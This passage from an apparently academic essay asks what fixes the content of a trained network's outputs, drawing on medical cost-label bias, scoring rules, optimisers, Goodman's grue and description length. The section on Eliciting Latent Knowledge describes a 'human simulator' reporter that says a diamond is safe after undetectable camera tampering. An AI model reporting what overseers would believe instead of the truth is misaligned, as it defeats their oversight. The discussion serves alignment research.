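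The researchers had the scores, the software's inputs and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients were also sicker than white patients with the same score by other measures, including blood pressure and the severity of diabetes. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

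The gap came from the label, which was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Race was not among the inputs. The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, for instance, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But spending on Black patients was about $1,800 a year lower than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. A program that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

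To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new models the same way on different labels and looked at the 3 per cent of patients each ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
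| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three labels are closely related, and a designer could have defended any of them, but the choice almost doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with a mixture of cost and health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

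On the labels-only reading, the original score stood for future cost, because spending fits the labels exactly. The learned-behaviour reading gives the same result, because the network had also learned to predict cost. Only the intended-property reading could make it a score for medical need, and only if we go by the intentions of the software's designers, who wanted to find people in need. The clerks who recorded the bills meant to record costs.

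If the score was about cost, it was roughly right about Black patients, and the hospitals' mistake was to use it as a measure of need. If it was about need, the score itself was wrong about them. The cost reading seems better, at least for the raw score, because it explains why changing the label changed what the software was good for. This reading doesn't excuse anyone, because a hospital that chooses patients by a correct estimate of their bills can still treat them unfairly, just as a bank can treat Lucie unfairly by turning her down because she rents.

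Later work suggests that a model's inputs, as well as its label, affect what it is good at detecting. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the health data, which Obermeyer's group had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The model with fewer inputs found more of these patients however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients.

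Another of their examples makes the explanation clearer. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences, so they may be less likely to offend again but are more likely to be arrested again. If the label is arrest, a model given the neighbourhood as an input will predict arrests better and may predict crimes worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out an input improves predictions of the property of interest when, with other inputs held equal, the input is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with that property, or the reverse. (Their proof for a single input assumes that the prediction changes in proportion to it.) If the labels differ from the truth only by independent random error, extra inputs generally help.

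The two health models are awkward for the labels-only reading. They had the same labels, so the formula implies that both outputs are about cost, although one is a better guide to need. A defender can reply that a cost estimate may be useful evidence of need without being about need. That seems right, but it means that a bank or hospital can't work out what a score is good for from its content alone.

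*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a method for catching a bad proxy before anyone uses it, on the choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. With a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available data, the method could identify which of the three gave the least biased label. People still have to think of the candidate labels and collect data on them.

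### When the label records what people believe

The labels for Pat's invented borrowers record only her opinion. SmartCredit's original labels were much the same, since they were assessors' verdicts. As with the cancer detector, the output could be about the property people were judging or about *being judged to have it*, and these differ only where people are wrong.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, discusses this using an imaginary security system called SmartVault, which protects a diamond. Its *predictor* forecasts what a camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out actions whose results look good to them. But some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine even though the diamond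 is gone. The predictor could forecast such a video correctly only if its internal state reflected the tampering.

Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train it on cases they can label with confidence, hoping it will also answer correctly when they can't tell.

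Training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond's position and translates it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If the diamond is safe, or a thief takes it in full view, both answer correctly. If a thief takes it after tampering undetectably with the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. People can't reliably label such cases, so both reporters fit every label that people get right.

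As with the loan assessors, the errors that matter are systematic. Where people make such errors, the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. The simulator can copy an error that follows from how people interpret the video, but it can't predict that someone will press the wrong key.

If the labels contain no mistakes, training favors whichever is simpler, the human simulator or the direct translator, and Christiano and colleagues argue that it could be either. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about what they see, whereas a direct translator needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor's state. This suggests the translator is simpler. But as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, the translation may keep getting longer, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor represents the room as atoms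 or fields, for example, the translator has to determine from those whether the room contains a diamond.

They also consider favouring reporters that compute their answers quickly. They think this is more promising because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they describe cases in which the simulator would still be faster. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A human simulator can still earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that a person would think possible given the video.

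These are deliberately constructed worst cases, so they show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually will. They also show that the simplest-property formula is ambiguous. In ordinary language, *the diamond is there* is simpler than *a person watching would conclude that the diamond is there*, because the longer description contains the shorter one. But the second may be simpler if we measure simplicity by how much we would have to add to the predictor. So when the diamond is gone, Cappelen and Dever's theory could make the reporter's "yes" false on the first measure and true on the second.

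### Strong students with weak supervisors

Experiments can partly answer whether a model learns the truth or its supervisor's mistakes. In 2023, OpenAI researchers began to study this with a weaker model in place of the human supervisor. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the method, they took a weak language model already trained for a task, used its answers as labels to train a stronger one, and tested whether the stronger model could outperform the weak one. They called this *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

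Suppose, for example, that the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model would get 90 per cent if trained on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75 per cent after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half of this 30-point gap. In the experiments, a model at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial fraction of the gap when supervised only by a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The stronger model had learned to do more than imitate its supervisor, although training rewarded it only for matching the supervisor's labels.

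Those models are now old, and later work has mostly tried to explain the effect and find its limits. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that the expected difference in error between student and supervisor depends on how far their answers diverge. They conclude that the student is more likely to do better than the supervisor if it approximates the supervisor's "posterior mean", which is roughly the supervisor's answer averaged over chance variation. This averaging can remove mistakes that vary by chance, but not those that every such supervisor would make.

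How long a model trains can also affect which property the labels fix. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed a simple image network supervising a slightly more complex student. With plenty of data, the student corrected the supervisor's wrong labels early in training, but further training could then make it worse, bringing it closer to the supervisor's mistakes.

Students with weak supervisors usually still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and *Trust Functions* (2026) describes this gap as persistent. Confidently wrong labels do the most harm when new cases differ from the training cases, and they can make learning fail altogether. To address this, the paper trains a separate function that uses a model's internal activity to identify which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

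*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what the student will inherit. In the paper's mathematical model, the student inherits some of the supervisor's errors and filters out the rest, and which ones it inherits depends on the student. Two supervisors with equally large errors can therefore leave the same student with different amounts of error, and the better supervisor for one student may be worse for another.

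This suggests that the labels alone don't determine which mistakes are random and which are systematic. If a supervisor mislabels pictures according to an intricate pattern, a small network that can't represent the pattern may treat the mistakes as noise, while a larger one learns them as a rule. The labels-only formula would give both networks' outputs the same content, either the truth or the supervisor's pattern, depending on how simple the pattern is by a standard unrelated to what either network can learn.

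## What difference do the scoring rule and the update rule make?

The simplest-property formula needs a scoring rule. So far that has been squared error, but designers can choose others. Cappelen and Dever think this choice could change what an output stands for, and they suggest the same, more briefly, about the update rule.

### Two ways to score a probability

SmartCredit assigns probabilities to "high risk" and "low risk", such as 0.8 and 0.2, and there is more than one way to measure how far these are from the label.

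The *Brier score* takes the gap between each probability and the right answer (1 for the category on the label, 0 for the other), squares the gaps and adds them up. *Log loss*, also called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the category on the label. It is the usual choice for training classifiers. Both rules average over all the cases, and lower scores are better.

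If the label is "high risk" and the network gives "high risk" a probability of p, then

Brier score = (1 − p)² + (0 − (1 − p))² = 2(1 − p)²

log loss = −log p

Cappelen and Dever compare two bad outputs for someone who really is high risk:

| Probability given to "high risk" | Brier score | Log loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

If a model lowers the probability it gives to the outcome that occurs from 0.01 to 0.001, its Brier score rises by less than 2 per cent and its log loss rises by 50 per cent. The Brier score cannot exceed 2, but log loss has no upper limit.

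Cappelen and Dever's printed formula for the Brier score has only the "high risk" term, which would give 0.9801 and 0.998001. Their arithmetic includes both terms, as does the definition in *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014). The wolf detector's score of 0.04 came from the one-term version. With two categories the terms are equal, so using the one-term version throughout halves every score without changing which is lowest.

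### Why both rules reward the same output

Since log loss punishes confident mistakes so heavily, we might expect it to teach a network something different. To check this, suppose that a group of applicants have identical files, so the network has to give them all the same output, p. A share q of them have the label "high risk". Each of these costs 2(1 − p)² on the Brier score and each of the others costs 2p², so the average is

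q × 2(1 − p)² + (1 − q) × 2p² = 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The last term depends only on the labels, so the network can reduce only 2(p − q)², which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

The average log loss also splits into a part that the network can't change and a part that it can:

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) = H(q) + D(q, p)

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

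H is the *entropy* of q, which measures how mixed the labels are. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far p is from q. As p increases, D changes at a rate proportional to (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so D falls until p reaches q and then rises. D is zero at p = q because both logarithms are log 1.

Statisticians call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if the true probability is the only output with the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit. Some natural-looking rules aren't strictly proper. Suppose the score was the size of the gap between the output p and the label, which is 1 for high risk and 0 otherwise. If three in ten of the group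 were high risk, the average gap would be 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p. This is smallest when p is 0, so the best output would be the one that means nobody in the group is high risk. Under *hinge loss*, another common rule, the best output shows only which label is more common (*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, 2021).

With enough data and a large enough network, the Brier score and log loss both reward the same output, the chance that a case like this one gets the label. They differ in how much they penalize other outputs. The table shows the average scores when q is 0.3.

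| Output | Average Brier score | Average log loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.588 | 0.603 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.332 |
| 0.3 | 0.420 | 0.265 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.301 |

On the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.5 are equally bad. On log loss, 0.1 is worse.

### The bitcoin speculators

Cappelen and Dever give an example in which two scoring rules give the same output different contents. SmartCredit often gives confident wrong answers about bitcoin speculators. Its output "high risk" might stand for *being high risk* or for the disjunctive property *being a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk non-speculator*. Cappelen and Dever suppose that the output would be anchored to *being high risk* if the formula uses the Brier score, and to the disjunctive property if it uses log loss.

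This is hard to accept in a case with 1,000 correctly labelled applicants, 50 of them speculators, of whom 25 are low risk. *High risk* matches every label, so it scores 0 under both rules. The disjunctive property misclassifies the 25 low-risk speculators, which gives it a Brier score of 2 × 25/1,000 = 0.05. Its log loss is infinite, because a perfect detector of that property would give "low risk" a probability of 0 for those 25 people, and −log 0 is infinite. *High risk* is also simpler, so on the labels-only reading it wins under both rules, and by a wider margin under log loss.

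The infinite score is a problem for the formula in other cases. Pat, the programmer, mislabelled three borrowers out of thousands, and a single mismatch gives a yes-or-no property an infinite log loss. The formula would therefore rule out *high risk* and keep *high risk or being A, B or C*. To avoid this, we have to soften the detector, so that it outputs 1 − ε for cases with the property and ε for cases without it, where ε is a small probability. If the property disagrees with a share m of the labels, the proof above implies that the best ε is m. The log loss is then H(m), and the Brier score of the same detector is 2m(1 − m). Both increase with m up to a half, so both rules rank the properties by how many labels they disagree with. The disjunctive property now has a log loss of about 0.05, but *high risk* still has 0.

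The example seems to confuse the network's outputs, which contain the confident mistakes, with the labels, which Cappelen and Dever's formula uses to score properties. The mistakes could matter on the learned-behaviour reading. Suppose the network is right about the 950 non-speculators. The two properties differ only over the 25 low-risk speculators, so the disjunctive property fits the outputs better only if the network calls at least 13 of those people "high risk". It may need more than 13, since it is also more complicated. The network's outputs for the 25 high-risk speculators make no difference, because both properties apply to those people.

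Log loss doesn't particularly encourage this behavior. If the network can't tell the speculators apart and half are high risk, both rules reward an output of 0.5 for all of them, which is no closer to the disjunctive property than to *high risk*.

Cappelen and Dever choose between the two versions of the formula by asking which would give users more knowledge. They think the log-loss version will tend to do better where a bad error would be especially harmful, as with a program that detects guilt. For SmartCredit, they say the answer depends on how common speculators are and whether the bank lends to them. Giving users more knowledge may be a good reason to *train* a guilt detector with log loss. But if it also settled what the program's outputs mean, then, oddly, "high risk" could change its meaning when the bank changed its lending policy, even if nobody retrained the program.

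### When the choice matters

Designers often count some errors more heavily than others. A bank might lose ten times as much from a missed defaulter as from a good customer it turns away, and so multiply the score for every "high risk" case by a *class weight* of 10. With a weight of w, the best output under either rule is no longer q but

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If the network can't tell the speculators apart, it should now output 5/5.5, or about 0.91, for all of them. On the learned-behaviour reading, the disjunctive property could win this way. On the labels-only reading, no weight can make it beat a property that fits every label, but weights can decide between two imperfect properties. If all errors count equally, a property that misses five defaulters beats one that wrongly includes 25 good customers. If each missed defaulter counts as ten errors, the first property loses, with a weighted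 error total of 50 against 25. Waghmare and Ziegel also describe scoring rules that people have adapted to reflect how serious different errors are while keeping the rules proper.

A network may also be too small to learn the right probability for every applicant. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants are high risk, and the network can use only one column of the file. One column records whether applicants rent or own their homes. Of the 500 renters, 380 are high risk, and of the 500 owners, 120 are. Another column records past bankruptcies. All 200 applicants with a bankruptcy are high risk, and so are 300 of the other 800.

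| Column used | Best outputs | Brier score | Log loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.76 if rented, 0.24 if owned | 0.365 | 0.239 |
| Bankruptcy | 1 if any, 0.375 if none | 0.375 | 0.230 |

The housing column does better on the Brier score, and the bankruptcy column does better on log loss. Adding more applicants in the same proportions wouldn't change this. Waghmare and Ziegel point out more generally that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Cappelen and Dever are therefore right that the scoring rule can affect which property a network detects, although their example doesn't show it.

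With limited data, even a large network may learn different things under different rules. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020) compares squared error with log loss for training standard language, speech and vision networks. Squared error did better in most of the language and speech experiments, and log loss did slightly better in vision. But these were ordinary benchmark tests, so they don't show whether the networks relied on different cues, meaning features of the input that could be used to predict the label.

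In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a simple linear model on 1,000 artificial cases, each a list of 300 numbers. One number always matched the label, another was ten times as large but matched only 90 per cent of the time, and the rest were noise. Training used log loss and continued until the model got every training case right and its average loss was about a billionth. They then tested the model on cases in which the large number matched the label only 10 per cent of the time. It got fewer than 40 per cent right, which is worse than guessing, although a perfect cue had been available throughout.

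Their explanation is that log loss never quite reaches zero. Before a network produces a probability, it computes a number that is positive for one label and negative for the other. The *margin* is how far that number lies on the correct side of zero. Log loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps enlarging the margins even after every answer is right. In a linear model, this pushes the weights towards the smallest set that gives every case a certain minimum margin. Because the unreliable input number is so large, a small weight on it produces a big margin for nine cases in ten, and the model can fit the rest by memorising their noise.

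Puli and colleagues tested four alternative rules that discourage large margins, three of their own and one from earlier work by others. With these rules, the model learned to use the perfect cue on the artificial task. The researchers also tested the rules on three standard datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the label. In Waterbirds, for example, most water birds appear against water. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst group, such as water birds on land, averaged over two runs.

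| Collection | Task | Log loss | The four alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | water bird or land bird | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | blond hair or not | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

The researchers used information about the groups to choose each network's settings for these results. When they did not use this information, the figure for log loss on CelebA fell to 57.5 per cent, while the alternatives scored between 70.3 and 76.7 per cent.

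The alternative rules are not proper, because they discourage the network from becoming certain even when the labels leave no doubt. So a proper rule guarantees that ideal training ends with the right probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that real training will reach them by using the right cue. Puli and colleagues also note that if the model can fit every training case, giving some cases more weight leads to the same final solution as ordinary log loss, whereas leaving some cases out can lead to a different one.

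On the labels-only reading, the scoring rule and the update rule don't affect content. In the artificial task, the reliable number fits every label and the large number fits only nine in ten, so the output stands for the reliable number whichever rules the designers use. On this reading, the model trained with log loss is often mistaken.

### The update rule

The accuracy of the CelebA networks trained with log loss varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the size of each change to the weights and how strongly training shrank the weights. Both settings are part of the update rule, which Cappelen and Dever's formula doesn't include.

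Cappelen and Dever discuss an extreme case in which SmartCredit's update rule is reversed, so that each change to the weights increases the error. The network will learn to output "high risk" for low-risk people, and they say that intuitively the content of its outputs should be reversed too. The learned-behaviour reading gives this answer. On the labels-only reading, "high risk" still means high risk, because the labels and the scoring rule haven't changed, and so nearly all the outputs are false. A defender of the labels-only reading could reply that labels fix an output's content only if training used them to reduce error, so the reversed network's outputs have no content of this kind. That restriction seems reasonable, but it has to be added to the formula.

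Ordinary update rules all reduce error, but in different ways. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) takes a small random batch of cases and changes each weight to reduce the error on them, in proportion to the weight's slope (how strongly the error responds to that weight). *Adam*, for years the default choice, also divides each change by the recent size of the weight's slope, so that weights with a weak effect move nearly as fast as weights with a strong one. *Muon*, a newer rule, has become popular because it trains networks faster. It treats a layer's weights as a grid, splits the proposed change to the grid into independent directions, and makes the change equally large in each.

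Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested whether the update rule affects which cue a network uses. They added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so that the shape and the pixel both predicted every label perfectly. They trained small image networks on these pictures with log loss, using either SGD or Muon, and then tested them on pictures in which each digit had the pixel that belonged to the digit before it. The networks trained with SGD followed the shape more often than the pixel, while those trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. Training with SGD for ten times as long did not change which cue the networks followed more often.

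Their explanation comes from a simplified network that they could analyse mathematically. In that network, gradient descent learns patterns in the data one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate. If the pixel is fairly dim, the shape is the stronger pattern, so SGD mostly learns the shape. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, networks trained with SGD did worse than those trained with Muon at recognising digits without the pixel.

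This helps explain an earlier result that points the other way. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a red patch on pictures of the digit 0 and a green patch on pictures of 1 and 2, trained networks to tell the two groups apart, and swapped the colours for the test. The network trained with SGD got 66.6 per cent right and the one trained with Adam got 86 per cent. They conclude that Adam is better at resisting *simplicity bias*, networks' tendency to settle on simple solutions. A coloured patch may be a strong pattern, like a bright pixel, in which case both studies could be right. Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam, too, could do worse than SGD with their pixels.

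In the pixel experiment, both cues match every label, so no scoring rule can separate them. On the labels-only reading, the output "4" stands for whichever cue is simpler, regardless of the update rule. If that is the pixel, a network that outputs "4" for a handwritten 4 with the pixel for 3 has made a mistake, even though everyone wanted that answer. On the learned-behaviour reading, "4" means something closer to the shape in the SGD network and something closer to the pixel in the Muon network. On this reading, a bank that switched from SGD to Muon could change what "high risk" means without changing any labels.

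The outputs alone also exaggerate how different the two networks are. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity in each network's last hidden layer, and it could recover both the shape and the pixel from either network. The update rule had affected how much each cue contributed to the answer, not whether the network had picked it up. Vasudeva and colleagues found something similar with pictures that combined a digit and a vehicle. In the group where the digit was misleading and accuracy was lowest, their SGD networks got under 1 per cent right, but retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised this to 71 per cent. (For Adam, the figures were 14 and 85 per cent.)

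The effect of an update rule can also depend on the scoring rule. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to continue sequences that go round a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. The training sequences included steps of two forwards but not two backwards. With squared error, the SGD network learned to continue the missing sequences almost as well as the forward ones, but the Muon network didn't. With log loss, neither network learned to continue them. SGD's advantage also disappeared when the researchers added some standard components to the network. All these experiments ran in minutes on one processor, so they don't establish how large networks behave. But if content depends on what a network has learned, it could depend on engineering details like these, which designers usually choose for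 speed and stability.

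## What makes one property simpler than another?

Suppose SmartCredit's designers stop collecting labels at the end of 2026, and every label fits *being high risk*. The labels also fit another property, *high-then-low*. An applicant has this property if the bank assesses her before 2030 and she is high risk, or assesses her later and she is low risk. Both properties score 0. A held-out test can't separate them, because the held-out cases also date from before 2030. But if the output "high risk" stands for *high-then-low*, from 2030 it will be true of the people who repay and false of the people who default.

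This example is adapted from one by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although they make incompatible predictions about emeralds first examined after that time.

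More labels would not solve the problem. A defaulter labelled "high risk" in 2030 would count against *high-then-low*, but not against a similar property that switches in 2040. So Cappelen and Dever need the other part of their formula, which selects the *simplest* property whose score is reliably low. *High-then-low* looks more complicated than *high risk* because its definition contains a date and an "or".

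### The choice of language

Goodman replied that this depends on which words we start with. The reverse property, *low-then-high*, applies to low-risk applicants assessed before 2030 and high-risk applicants assessed later. Suppose some bankers grew up with these two words and have never heard ours. To explain "high risk" to them, we would have to say that it applies to people who are high-then-low and assessed before 2030, or low-then-high and assessed later. In their language, our property is the one whose definition needs a date and an "or". The two languages mirror each other exactly, so no test of grammatical form can show that ours is the right one for measuring simplicity.

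*New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983) makes a similar point about scientific theories. For any theory, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate F that applies to things only in a world where the theory is true, and then state the whole theory as "everything is F". A bank could likewise invent a short word for *being Ana, Dina or Femi*.

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one whose terms people have used more in past predictions. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better entrenched. This rule favours *high risk* over *high-then-low*. It helps less with the original loan table, because "late payment" and "renting" are both familiar terms with long histories.

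### Kolmogorov complexity

Computer scientists have a more exact measure of simplicity, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. For a property, K is the length of the shortest program that takes a description of an applicant and returns 1 if she has the property and 0 if she doesn't. No general method can find the shortest program, so researchers have to estimate K.

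Programs are also written in a language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much the choice of language matters. Let U and V be two general-purpose programming languages. In U, we can write an interpreter, which is a program that runs programs written in V. Suppose it is c bits long. If we put it in front of any V program, we get a U program that does the same thing, so for every property P

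K_U(P) ≤ K_V(P) + c

An interpreter in the other direction, c′ bits long, gives the corresponding limit on K_V(P). Neither c nor c′ depends on P. If a property takes billions of bits to specify in one language and each interpreter takes thousands, the choice of language makes almost no difference to the length of the property's description.

Changing languages can still reverse which of two properties is simpler, because the difference between their lengths can change by as much as c + c′. Under the theorem, *high-then-low* could take 30 bits more than *high risk* in our language, because its description must also check the date and reverse the answer, but 30 bits less in the other bankers' language.

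Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes that with finite data we can choose a language to suit any measure of simplicity. Musat mentions a recent proposal by Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland to prefer programs that are short for someone who has all the existing information. That would count against *high-then-low* if that information includes how people classify borrowers. But simplicity would then depend on what information one has, and the network and its users may have different information.

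### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis thinks that some properties are objectively more *natural* than others, whatever language anyone speaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* suggests "arbitrary" as the opposite of "natural" in this sense. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, being negatively charged is far more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. To block the trick with F, Lewis would compare theories only after stating them in a vocabulary whose basic words stand for perfectly natural properties.

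Lewis uses the same idea to explain meaning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that if the only constraint on what our words mean is that our theories come out true, then nearly any consistent theory will be true, because some assignment of meanings will make it so. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis replies that there must be a further constraint, and proposes that natural properties are more *eligible* to be meant. Eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. The class of grue things is less eligible still, but much more eligible than a random collection. The right interpretation best balances eligibility against fit with what people say and think.

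An unnatural property can therefore win if something favours it. In *New Work*, Lewis discusses Kripke's example of *quaddition*, which gives the same results as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers is above a certain limit. A student who has only added small numbers has done nothing that distinguishes the two. Lewis says she means addition by default, because "quadding is worse by a disjunction". To mean quaddition, she would have to say or think something to indicate it. Similarly, nothing in SmartCredit's training favours *high-then-low*, so *high risk* wins.

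This answer suits a network because it doesn't require anyone to intend anything. Lewis insists that we don't make natural properties eligible by deciding to talk about them. If we did, the words or thoughts we used to decide would need interpreting too, and Putnam's problem would arise again.

Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that the job of physics is to discover such classes, including mass and charge, and that ordinary properties have some eligibility because they can be defined, at length, from the physical ones. Williams's *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* examines the resulting measure, on which a property is more natural the shorter its definition in perfectly natural terms.

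This makes Lewis's measure hard to apply to loans. Late payment and renting both depend on contracts, money and law, and nobody could define either in terms of mass and charge, let alone say which definition would be shorter. The measure gives the right answer about *high-then-low*, which was already clear, but no usable answer about late payment and renting. Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. He doubts, for instance, that rabbits are much more eligible than undetached parts of rabbits.

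Philosophers also disagree about whether to accept naturalness. Dorr and Hawthorne report that some have adopted it enthusiastically while others think it has made metaphysics worse. Eddon and Meacham, in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, try to reconstruct Lewis's theories, including his theory of reference, without perfectly natural properties. Any replacement for these properties still needs a way to rank *high risk* above *high-then-low*, so it can't treat every vocabulary as equally good.

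### A price for exceptions

Lewis admits that the trade-off between eligibility and fit is vague. Cappelen and Dever's formula is vague about it too, because they don't say how low a "reliably low" score has to be. The principle of *minimum description length* makes the trade-off exact by measuring simplicity and fit in the same unit.

Suppose you want to send a colleague the labels for a set of applicants whose files she already has. You could send her a rule for working out the labels and corrections for its mistakes. The *two-part description length* is the total number of bits in the rule and the corrections, and the best rule minimizes this total.

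Suppose rule A takes 20 bits to state and gets 2 per cent of the labels wrong, while rule B takes 200 bits and gets them all right. In an efficient code, an event with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. With rule A, confirming a correct label costs −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.029 bits, and correcting a wrong one costs −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.64 bits. The average cost per case is

0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 0.141 bits

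The entropy H(0.02), with logarithms to base 2, is about 0.141 bits per case. For n cases, rule A therefore takes 20 + 0.141n bits and rule B takes 200.

| Cases | Rule A | Rule B | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 91 bits | 200 bits | A |
| 1,000 | 161 bits | 200 bits | A |
| 2,000 | 303 bits | 200 bits | B |

The change happens at about 1,273 cases, when the corrections to rule A total 180 bits, the difference in length between the two rules.

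In the wolf detector's training set, the presence or absence of snow failed to match the label in 4 per cent of the photographs. Recording these exceptions takes about 0.242 bits per photograph, or 242 bits for the 1,000 photographs. *Being a wolf* is therefore the better choice only if specifying it takes less than 242 bits more than specifying *being photographed in snow*. If we had to specify wolves in terms of pixels, the difference would surely be larger. If it were 10,000 bits, the designers would need about 41,000 photographs with the same mixture of backgrounds before *wolf* became the better choice.

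This is sensible advice about evidence, because someone with few cases should hesitate to replace a simple rule with a complicated one just to remove a few exceptions. It is odder as a theory of meaning. Suppose a bank increases its database from 1,000 cases to 2,000 while its assessors keep applying the same standard. If description length determines content, "high risk" could change from standing for property A to standing for property B.

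We could avoid this by asking which property would be selected given unlimited labels from the same source. But then every systematic mistake with a finite description would become part of the content. For example, the prejudiced assessors label all self-employed applicants "high risk", so a tenth of their labels are wrong. Correcting those labels one by one takes about 0.469 bits per case. If adding "or self-employed" to the rule takes 20 bits, the longer rule gives a shorter total description after 43 cases. A fixed threshold, such as accepting any score below 0.15, would keep *high risk* however many labels the assessors produced, but we would need a reason for choosing that threshold.

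### Three mistakes in 5,000 labels

Random mistakes raise a different problem. Suppose Pat's three mislabelled borrowers, A, B and C, are in a database of 5,000. The number of ways to choose three cases from 5,000 is

(5,000 × 4,999 × 4,998) / 6 ≈ 20.8 billion

so it takes log₂ of that number, about 34 bits, to identify the right three. (The code in the previous example would take about 36 bits, because it leaves open how many exceptions there are.)

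We can put those 34 bits in either part of the description. If the rule is *high risk*, we list A, B and C as exceptions. If the rule is *high risk or being A, B or C*, the rule is 34 bits longer and there are no exceptions. The total length is the same, so description length doesn't determine whether Pat's slips are mistakes or part of what the output means.

Cappelen and Dever's wording of the formula doesn't add the two parts together, so if both scores count as reliably low, the formula still selects the simpler property, *high risk*.

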